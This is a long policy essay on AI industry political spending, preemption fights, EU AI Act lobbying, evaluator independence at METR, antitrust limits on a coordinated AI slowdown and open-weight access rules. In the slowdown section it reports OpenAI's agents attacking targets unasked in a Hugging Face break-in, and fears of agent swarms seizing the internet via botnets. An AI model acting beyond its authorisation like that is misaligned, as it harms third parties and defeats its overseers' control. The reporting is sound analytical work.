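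The AI and cryptocurrency industries' super PACs together spent $250 million on these elections and lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the following morning, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Crypto groups spent $170 million of that, and AI groups, including those that favour regulation, spent $79 million. The combined result is therefore better evidence of crypto's failure than of AI's.

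Win rates are no better a guide, because a group can raise its own by backing candidates who are sure to win. According to White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), the main crypto network claims 86 victories in 93 races. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Tomorrow Together, a safety group that supports AI regulation, won all six of its races, but six is a small sample and the group chose where to spend.

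Democrats did well generally, so many Republicans whom the AI groups supported might have lost anyway. In one poll, 56 per cent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more named corruption or the cost of living. Hiscott and Hendrycks conclude that AI's effect on the congressional results is unclear, even though they work for the Center for AI Safety, which would have reason to claim a victory for its cause.

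Election results also don't show the effect Eliosoff worried about. If a legislator drops a bill because a super PAC might spend $8 million against its sponsor, the super PAC has won without buying an advertisement, and nobody may know. The threat works only if legislators believe the super PAC can defeat them, so the poor results of 2026 have probably weakened it.

### The campaign to override state laws

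The attempt to override state AI laws is a useful test of industry influence, because the companies' aim was clear and Congress voted on it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the ban too. Anthropic opposed it, as did many state officials and child-safety groups. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, which had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations, negotiated a shorter ban and then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

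Leading the Future started the following month, so it was not responsible for the first attempt. That autumn, Republican leaders tried again by seeking to add an override to the annual defence bill. The group joined this second attempt, and its advocacy arm announced a $10 million campaign for a national AI law. Congress left the override out again.

President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration disliked. Sacks had championed the policy as the White House's AI adviser, so the order looks more like a result of his influence than of election money, though the President had favoured light regulation since taking office. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and California's SB 53 took effect on schedule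 a few weeks later.

In 2026 the effort to override state AI rules moved into larger bills, such as the FRONTIER Act and a draft that Anthropic circulated, which offered federal rules in exchange. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that super PACs were meanwhile spending to block state rules and punish the legislators who pushed them. But as of mid-September, Congress had imposed no rules on AI (*Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, ABC News, 2026). The lack of a federal law is a partial success for companies that want light regulation.

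The stalemate could have happened without industry money. Congress has also repeatedly failed to pass a bipartisan bill on children's safety online, and when a reporter asked Senator Rick Scott about AI, he asked in reply whether Congress had even passed a budget. By September the heads of three leading AI companies were asking for more oversight and the President was calling such efforts a "conspiracy", which suggests that the companies had not captured Washington.

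It is more plausible that the industry helped soften a state law, New York's RAISE Act. Leading the Future named Bores, who had co-written the act, as its first target in November 2025, a month before Governor Hochul and the state's legislators agreed to soften it. The threat may have encouraged them, but so may the companies' direct lobbying, a milder Californian law they could copy, and Trump's order, which came out the week before the agreement. The record doesn't show which mattered most.

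### The former minister and the European AI Act

Europe has a clearer case of one person using government experience to influence legislation. Cédric O was France's junior minister for digital affairs until 2022 and was known as a critic of big technology companies. He then became a co-founding adviser to Mistral, and in 2023 he lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the start-up from regulatory requirements. Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees independently mentioned him as an example of the revolving door.

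That November, as negotiators were trying to finish the Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for foundation models with codes of conduct. This was close to what Mistral wanted. The December deal kept binding rules but applied the strictest only to the largest models and excused open-source developers from some of the others. Mistral was then known for open-weight models. In February 2024 it released its best model without the weights and announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed members of the European Parliament who had heard it argue for Europe's independence from American companies.

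The text changed in Mistral's favor while its adviser, O, was lobbying for that, and O had recently served in the French government, which pressed for the change. It is harder to say that he caused it. France wanted a national AI champion and Germany already had one in Aleph Alpha, so both governments had their own reasons to object. Open-source developers across Europe had been asking for an exemption since before Mistral existed. O probably made France's opposition better informed and perhaps firmer, but Mistral failed to keep binding rules out of the Act even with three large governments on its side.

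### Can evaluators be independent of the labs?

Governments will depend on outside evaluators to tell them whether models are dangerous, so people could also influence policy through the evaluators. Wei and colleagues' interviewees worried that AI auditors attend the same events as the companies they audit and may come to share those companies' assumptions. Much of the argument concerns METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their systems. In September 2026 Amodei promised to embed METR's staff at Anthropic, and in October Anthropic began giving them employee-like access.

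Karpf objects that such monitors will either join the industry or be outmatched by it. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs paying around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who sits at the next desk, has the same skills and earns a fifth as much will sooner or later apply for a job there. Matching the salaries would take a lot of money, which Karpf expects to come from people who are also deeply invested in the company. Amodei compared the evaluators to supervisors inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because the law requires it. Karpf thinks a better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

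The Andersen comparison fits badly on fees. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, around half of it for consulting. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from frontier labs' employees. According to an earlier post by its founder, Beth Barnes, METR was once open to employee donations if they came from people below the senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. However, METR still uses a lot of free model access provided by AI companies.

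Some of METR's other funding is linked to Anthropic investors. METR takes grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends, mostly with Jaan Tallinn's money, and grants from Schmidt Sciences, which the former Google chief Eric Schmidt co-founded. Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round and Schmidt took part in it. This is a conflict of interest even if neither man gives METR instructions, since someone who owns part of a company gains when an evaluator calls it safe. METR's other funders also include Pew, the Packard Foundation and Britain's AI Security Institute, which have no obvious stake in Anthropic.

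Friendships may matter more than money. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges credits METR for its candour, but argues that professional rules would disqualify an accountant with ties like these. METR could hire from outside this social circle, but until recently few outsiders knew how to test a frontier model for signs that it might escape control.

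METR's publications are a better test of its independence than its address. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed one part of Anthropic's case that its models were safe. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any of it. They reported that Anthropic removed nothing, and that they reworded a few passages in response to its comments but changed none of their conclusions. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, without the employee-like access that Anthropic announced that month.

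Two weeks later METR published a much deeper study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. A small team had spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, staffing, computing power and surveys, and had interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a summary of the results, reports that Anthropic seemed to be improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on which benchmarks METR used and how.

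A reader can't do much to narrow that range. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. METR had secured the right to say that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. This is much more than an ordinary contractor could reveal, and Anthropic's reason is believable. But when the public can't see the evidence, it has to trust the evaluator's judgement, so the evaluator's friends and funders matter more.

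On the same day, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. This is decent evidence that METR will say unwelcome things. But the disagreement was fairly easy for both of them, because it concerned earlier models and METR wasn't asking Anthropic to stop anything.

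Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. Anthropic named both METR and Accenture as evaluators. METR meets that standard, but it is less clear that Accenture does. Anthropic and Accenture set up a joint business group in December 2025 to sell Anthropic's models to large firms, so Accenture earns money when customers trust those models.

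Gyges's other complaints, about staffing and authority, would apply even if METR's staff had no personal ties to Anthropic. METR lists about 25 technical staff for the whole industry, while a frontier lab employs thousands of people, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. A law could give evaluators authority, as Karpf wants, but it wouldn't guarantee that they would use it. In 2009 a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks they worked inside, despite their legal powers. METR's evaluators have no such powers, and nobody will know how independent they are until they object to a release that Anthropic badly wants to make.

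## Would an agreed slowdown among AI companies be a cartel?

A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to compete less, usually by fixing prices or limiting how much they sell. In September 2026 the heads of several frontier labs said publicly that AI should improve more slowly for the sake of safety. Under the most detailed proposal, the labs would agree on limits. American antitrust law gives such reasons much less weight than the labs might hope.

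### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Taken literally, that would ban many ordinary contracts, so courts forbid only unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. An agreement between two small companies to share a laboratory would usually pass. But a few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, or in themselves. Competitors who agree on a price, for example, can't defend themselves by showing that the price was fair.

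Agreements to limit output are also normally illegal per se. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a joint pause would be such an agreement, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. An agreement to improve models more slowly is less obviously a limit on output, since a lab could keep to it and still answer twice as many questions. But AI companies compete largely by releasing better models, so agreeing to postpone them would give subscribers a worse model for their money, just as builders get less cement for their money when cement makers agree to sell fewer bags.

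Governments have already used this reasoning against carmakers. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Most of the legal dispute over an AI slowdown is about whether it matters that the carmakers held back a technology that protected the public, while the labs say they would be holding back one that endangers it.

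Courts occasionally apply the rule of reason even to agreements that limit output. The Supreme Court did so in 1984 for a cap on televised college football, because a sports league can't exist unless its teams agree on some things. It still struck down the cap. AI companies don't need one another's agreement to sell a chatbot, so they would find it harder to get a slowdown judged under the rule of reason.

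### From Amodei's essay to the White House

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Second, in the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents had attacked targets without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He argued that taking an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. He did not propose to stop training models.

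His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever the others did, though critics doubt that such evaluators can stay independent.
2. Frontier labs in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
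3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Only the second step raises the antitrust problem, because a lab can admit evaluators by itself and governments can make treaties. Amodei called some forms of coordination "legally challenging". He wanted the government to mediate the labs' discussions, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as the Associated Press quotes him.

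Rival leaders agreed the same day. Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour, according to the court complaint summarised in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path forward and linked it to an industry standards body he had proposed two months earlier. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and committed OpenAI to the first step.

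Two days later Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law "to begin the work of providing this confidence". He seems to have meant confidence in OpenAI's safety, which a company can provide without limiting its pace. But the next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

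On 29 September President Trump signed an accord with Amodei, Musk, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised strong internal controls, an independent auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the accord also includes protections against AI systems gaining unauthorised access. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes him as saying, "They're going to be policing each other."

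These promises concern how carefully each company checks its systems, and none limits how fast the companies can go. The accord therefore poses little antitrust risk, but it also does little to carry out Amodei's second step. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to. Even if the accord had included a speed limit, Trump's signature would not have made it lawful. In 1940 oil companies accused of propping up petrol prices argued that federal officials had known of their scheme and approved. The Supreme Court held that this approval gave them no immunity, because Congress had not authorised those officials to grant it.

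### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, between the essay and the accord, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. The subscribers are from Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They make a single claim, under Section 1, in *Buist v. Anthropic*, which is in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They want an injunction against the alleged agreement and triple damages on behalf of paying subscribers across the country.

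Antitrust plaintiffs usually complain of a higher price. These plaintiffs allege a "quality-adjusted overcharge", meaning that the price stayed the same while the product improved less than competition would have made it improve. Suppose that a subscriber pays $20 a month for a service that would have been worth $22 without the agreement. The loss is $2 a month. For 10 million subscribers over a year it comes to $240 million, which the court would triple to $720 million. (These numbers are invented.)

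The plaintiffs rely on the companies' public statements. They say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", by the essay, the replies and Lehane's remark. According to Stan, they have no internal documents or confidential witnesses, and they cite Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk. They also allege that company representatives have met regularly in a working group since July. They don't allege that the safety fears are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety.

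Companies can form an illegal agreement in public and without signing anything. In 1939 the Supreme Court considered the case of a Texas cinema manager who had written to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients, to propose restrictions on cheaper cinemas. The distributors largely complied, and the Court allowed the inference that they had agreed with one another. This precedent helps the subscribers. The companies will probably prefer a 2007 case, *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, in which customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. One chief executive had said publicly that competing there might make a quick dollar but would not be right. The Court still dismissed the suit, because each company had its own reasons to stay in its own territory.

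The statement "Dario is right" doesn't commit SpaceXAI to anything specific, and Altman committed OpenAI only to accepting evaluators. The alleged working group is better evidence of an agreement, but its members could have discussed tests for biological weapons without mentioning release dates. Internal records would probably settle whether the companies had an agreement, but the plaintiffs can normally demand them only if the judge first finds an agreement plausible.

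The loss is even harder to show. The plaintiffs concede that models take months to develop, so an agreement made in September could not yet have affected the products on sale. They argue that it has already changed the companies' incentives. In October and November, however, Google and Anthropic models alternately led Artificial Analysis's index, which suggests the companies were still competing. OpenAI did halt the rollout of a new model in late September, and Anthropic later delayed a training run, but if each company would have done so on its own, no agreement caused the subscribers a loss. An injunction may be easier to win than damages, since it requires only a threatened loss.

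As of 3 October the plaintiffs had served all four companies, whose responses were due on 14 and 15 October. No judge had certified the class of subscribers or ruled on any of the allegations. The first case conference is scheduled for 23 December.

### Is safety a defence?

American engineers tried a similar defence in the 1970s. The ethics code of the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade members to discuss prices until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competing on price would tempt engineers to do cheap and dangerous work. Amodei makes the same kind of argument when he warns about "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives".

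The Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument in 1978, calling it "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It held that Congress had already chosen competition, so a defendant can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition is bad for the public. The Court reached this conclusion without finding that cheap bridges were safe. It added that badly made cars, drugs and aircraft parts can also do serious harm, and that judges can't protect people from that harm by giving manufacturers monopoly privileges.

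Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards AI companies if their pauses were monitored and triggered by tests, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any sale. But an unsafe bridge also mostly endangers people who are not the engineer's clients. The labs' best distinction is scale, since a bridge collapse could not destroy civilisation. Even a judge who fully accepted that distinction might leave it to Congress to create an exception.

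The labs would do better to describe safety as part of the product. A company buying an AI agent wants one that won't break into other people's computers, but has no good way to check. Common tests would help customers compare agents, and the 1978 ruling left room for professional rules that promote competition. This argument supports shared tests and incident reports quite well, but not a fixed limit on how much each lab can improve its models per year, which would apply even to labs whose models pass every test.

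### Who wants an exemption?

Hardly anyone outside the AI companies supports an antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The companies have asked for both a binding rule and an exemption, which made Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission doubt their sincerity. The two requests can be consistent, since a company might want permission to coordinate until a binding rule arrives. But Congress would feel less pressure to write the rule if it granted the exemption first. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said "there is no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate in this way.

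The Trump administration's "moat-digging" complaint fits a voluntary slowdown badly, because four companies that slowed down would give competitors a chance to catch up. The money the labs would save is a better reason for suspicion. Racing is enormously expensive, and if the labs agreed to race less, they could charge the same for subscriptions while spending less on each new model. Amodei's assurance that they could slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage" should therefore comfort investors more than customers. Karpf agrees that the present race is likely to lead to terrible outcomes, but he also points out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed the slowdown.

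Hanley and Rao, who called the request a ruse, work for the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute. They could support cooperation on safety and still oppose the request. An exemption would remove the main legal penalty for letting a discussion of dangerous capabilities turn into one about release dates, and outsiders would find it hard to tell when that had happened.

*AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, collects antitrust experts' views on whether a safety slowdown should get special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would be useful. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another warned that if safety could excuse harm to competition, companies would soon offer other social goals as excuses.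 A third opposed an exemption but wanted the government to regulate AI in advance. The Chamber chose the experts, so this is not a poll of the profession, but it is striking that most of a business lobby's panel and the Open Markets Institute both reject the companies' request.

### How the labs could slow down lawfully

A lab can always pause by itself, because Section 1 applies only to agreements. Altman said on the day of the accord that OpenAI was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". But rivals may carry on while one lab pauses. In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed the Future of Life Institute's letter asking labs to pause for six months, and no lab did.

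Anthropic has tried to avoid this problem by saying that it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. That is legally riskier than simply pausing, because it resembles an invitation to coordinate. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, after its chief executive told stock analysts on a call how the company would end a price war with its only rival. The commission acted under a separate law that private plaintiffs can't use, and it didn't need to show that the rival had accepted.

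The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a more organised scheme. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other developers, who stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. Felstead compares three versions:

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each lab decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure | Low, because the labs have no agreement |
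| Shared auditor | Each lab signs a separate contract with one auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses | Intermediate, because one lab's failed test still holds back another lab's products |
| Formal agreement | The labs promise one another to pause | High, and possibly illegal per se |

To trust a pause, the labs need firm commitments, notifications, verification and penalties for cheating, all of which would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

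AI companies can also lobby together. Since a 1961 case about railways campaigning against lorry firms, the Supreme Court has generally protected joint requests to government, even when the motive is selfish. The *Buist* plaintiffs accept that the companies may ask for regulation or an exemption. But the protection covers only the request, so companies that limit output while they wait for an answer still risk antitrust liability.

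A standards body of the kind Hassabis proposed could write common tests, and one of the Chamber's experts thought such a body might work under existing law. It would need to stop its members from voting in their own commercial interest. In a case decided in 1988, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with 230 new members to keep plastic conduit out of its code. The Supreme Court refused them antitrust immunity, although some of the fire risks they cited may have been real. A standard that requires models to pass certain tests before release slows down only labs that fail or haven't finished testing, so it is much easier to defend than one that sets the speed of development.

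The experts prefer agency guidance. The Justice Department can issue a business review letter, which tells a company whether the department currently intends to challenge its plan. In 2020 it quickly approved joint efforts to distribute medical supplies during the pandemic. By June 2026, the department and the Federal Trade Commission had also opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors. But a business review letter doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so if the government had given Amodei his narrow waiver in this form, the four subscribers could still have sued.

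Another law, the Defense Production Act, offers stronger protection. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, with officials present at the meetings, and gives companies that follow these agreements a defence against antitrust suits. Nobody has tested whether an AI slowdown would qualify, and Trump seems unlikely to try. Hours before he signed the accord, he said he would "never stifle the growth" of AI.

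The safest route legally is a statute that orders every frontier developer to stop at a defined danger point, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. A statute would also bind a company that refused to join a voluntary agreement. Amodei moved in this direction in November by asking Congress for compulsory pacing. Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term.

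## Do limits on who may hold powerful AI leave too much power in a few hands?

If anyone can run an AI model that helps people make biological weapons, somebody will eventually misuse it. But if only a few companies and governments can run it, they gain power over everyone who can't. Most rules about access reduce one of these dangers and increase the other.

### The dilemma in numbers

Suppose 1,000 organisations hold a dangerous model, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it or letting somebody else do so. The chance that they all avoid one for a year is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63 per cent.

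Now suppose that only three organisations hold the model. Each is more tempted to abuse its position, because hardly anyone could stop it, so assume that each has a 5 per cent chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one does so that year is 1 − 0.95<sup>3</sup>, or about 14 per cent.

These numbers are invented, and they favour the small group. Other assumptions, also invented, give different answers:

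| | 1,000 holders: chance of catastrophic misuse | 3 holders: chance of abuse of power |
|---|---|---|
| One year, as above | 63% | 14% |
| Ten years | Over 99.9% | 79% |
| One year, if defences stop 90% of misuse | 10% | 14% |
| One year, if abuse needs two of the three holders | 63% | 0.7% |

Defences would need to stop only about 85 per cent of misuse to make the two chances equal. Over ten years, neither arrangement is tolerable without further protection.

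The calculation also assumes that the holders behave independently. If one president appoints the heads of all three organisations, they might all turn bad together, and requiring two of them to agree would then leave the chance at 5 per cent instead of 0.7 per cent. Likewise, if all 1,000 organisations rely on the same safety filter, anyone who learns to beat it at one organisation can beat it at all of them.

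Severity matters as much as probability. With the original numbers, the small group is the worse choice only if its abuse of power would be more than about 4.4 times as bad as a catastrophic misuse. That is possible, since a dictatorship that no longer needs human soldiers could last for generations, but a pandemic that killed a billion people could also do permanent damage.

### Bostrom's urn

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019), the best-known philosophical case for limits, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and inventions can't be undone. As an example, Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. He considers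 it lucky that a real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three parts. States can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

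Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. Persuading half of them to change their minds might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether it would take thousands of such people to cause devastation or just one. He also thinks stopping technological development altogether is unrealistic, though he would slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones.

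The remaining options are policing and world governance. In Bostrom's most extreme example, everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers step in when it flags something suspicious. At $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of world income. The system might take years to build, and a black ball might come with only days of warning, so Bostrom considers building the system in advance and keeping it on standby.

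Some of the measures are much milder. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could sell DNA synthesis as a service, so that nobody else needs to own a synthesis machine. AI companies do much the same when they offer a model through their own servers and keep its weights private.

Bostrom concedes that surveillance could protect despots and stifle unpopular beliefs, and that a world government could become a single point of failure. He doesn't judge whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. In Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he says he has yet to see a data series showing this, and warns that reasoning from extreme cases can produce bad policy. His demand for evidence is fair, though data on past attacks would give little warning of a weapon that nobody had used yet.

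### What governments do with a frightened public

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who then worked at institutes that study existential risk, worry more about attempts to prevent a catastrophe. They argue that any such attempt has risks of its own, which their field had neglected. One, which they call the "Stomp Reflex", is that governments respond to a threat by taking emergency powers and then keep them. Kemp made the same argument that year in an article for BBC Future, which CSER's *The 'Stomp Reflex'* (2021) summarises.

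The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it underpinned surveillance that the public discovered only in 2013. Nuclear weapons are a closer parallel to AI because they could destroy civilisation. Fear of a sudden attack led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear launch, and to build up military secrecy that Cremer and Kemp think did little to stop the weapons spreading.

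Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, compared countries' emergency laws statistically and found that natural disasters of similar severity killed more people where the constitution gave the executive greater emergency powers. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. Basic rights also suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency. But countries that give their leaders such powers may differ in other ways, such as having worse hospitals, and natural disasters are a poor guide to threats that people could prevent.

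Governments do sometimes give up emergency powers. Britain introduced compulsory identity cards in 1939 and abolished them in 1952, seven years after the war ended. Cremer and Kemp's examples show that abuse of emergency powers is a serious danger, but not how often it happens when governments are granted them.

They criticize Bostrom more sharply. They say the groups most likely to create catastrophic technologies are armies, powerful states and enormous technology firms, which would also run the surveillance. Limiting AI to these groups would leave it with those the critics trust least. They would rather stop some dangerous technologies from being developed at all, and cite a 1976 convention that seems to have ended research on using the weather as a weapon.

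In principle, a ban on advanced AI avoids the dilemma, because nobody can abuse a model that doesn't exist. But it would probably be harder to achieve than the ban on weather weapons, since armies gave up little by abandoning those and AI companies are worth trillions of dollars. It would also need inspectors with a lot of power, which is the danger Cremer and Kemp themselves warn about.

### What does publishing a model add to the risk?

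*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) explains that a developer who publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies or see what people do with them, and that users can train the safeguards away. But publishing the weights lets a hospital run the model without sending patients' records to anyone, and lets outside researchers examine how it works. People who download an open model can also change what it may say, which a closed model's developer decides alone. If many products depend on the same closed model, they may all fail in the same way.

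To judge the danger, Kapoor and colleagues ask about marginal risk, meaning how much an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models or older tools such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) sets out their test in six steps:

1. Specify the threat, including who would attack whom and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
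3. Examine the defences that already exist.
4. Provide evidence of how much publishing the weights would add.
5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

A criminal who wants to send scam emails can write them himself or ask a closed chatbot for an innocent-looking business letter. Spam filters and banks' fraud checks catch some of his attempts, whichever tool he uses. An open model might let him send more emails, but the hard part is still getting past the filters and getting the money. An open model might make more difference to someone planning a biological attack, because that person may lack expert advice and the existing defences are slow.

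Kapoor and colleagues considered seven kinds of misuse and found that most earlier studies had not clearly assessed the marginal risk. They did not conclude that open models were safe, but they thought the added risk was low in some cases, such as finding software vulnerabilities, because defenders could use the same tools. They were writing in early 2024, before models like Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Amodei says "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" in 2026. Assessing marginal risk is still useful, but researchers have to do it again for each new generation of models.

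The test can also miss risk that builds up over successive releases. If each new open model carries only 8 per cent more risk than the last, every release looks harmless, but after ten releases the risk has more than doubled. A regulator would need to compare each model with a fixed starting point as well as with its predecessor.

### Can Washington restrict open models?

Congress considered several limits on release in 2026. In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, House members proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A shutdown order could stop a model on a company's servers but not the copies of an open model on other people's computers. In September, Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026,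 *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two weeks later, the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

By December, there were three serious bills: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

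Regulators can block open weights only before release, so rules like these affect open developers more than closed ones. A closed company can still fix a model after release, even on the same afternoon it discovers a danger. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), the technology adviser Eric Miller argues that Amodei's similar June proposal would force small developers' customers to rent models from companies like Anthropic. The proposal doesn't single out open models, but if the strongest models can't pass the tests as open weights, people who need them will have to rent them.

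Licensing might also be unconstitutional. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says any licensing system should include protections for speech, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. American courts have generally required short deadlines and quick judicial review when officials license speech such as films. Those protections would help even if weights are not speech, because they make it harder for officials to refuse a licence to a company they dislike.

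American law also applies to only some developers. Chinese labs are now the global default for open-weight AI, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026). Two Republican House committee chairs reported in November that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor use Chinese models, and warned that removing them later would take years. If the US government stopped American companies from publishing weights, these customers might keep using Chinese models. About as many people would then hold a capable model, but Chinese developers would decide its default behavior.

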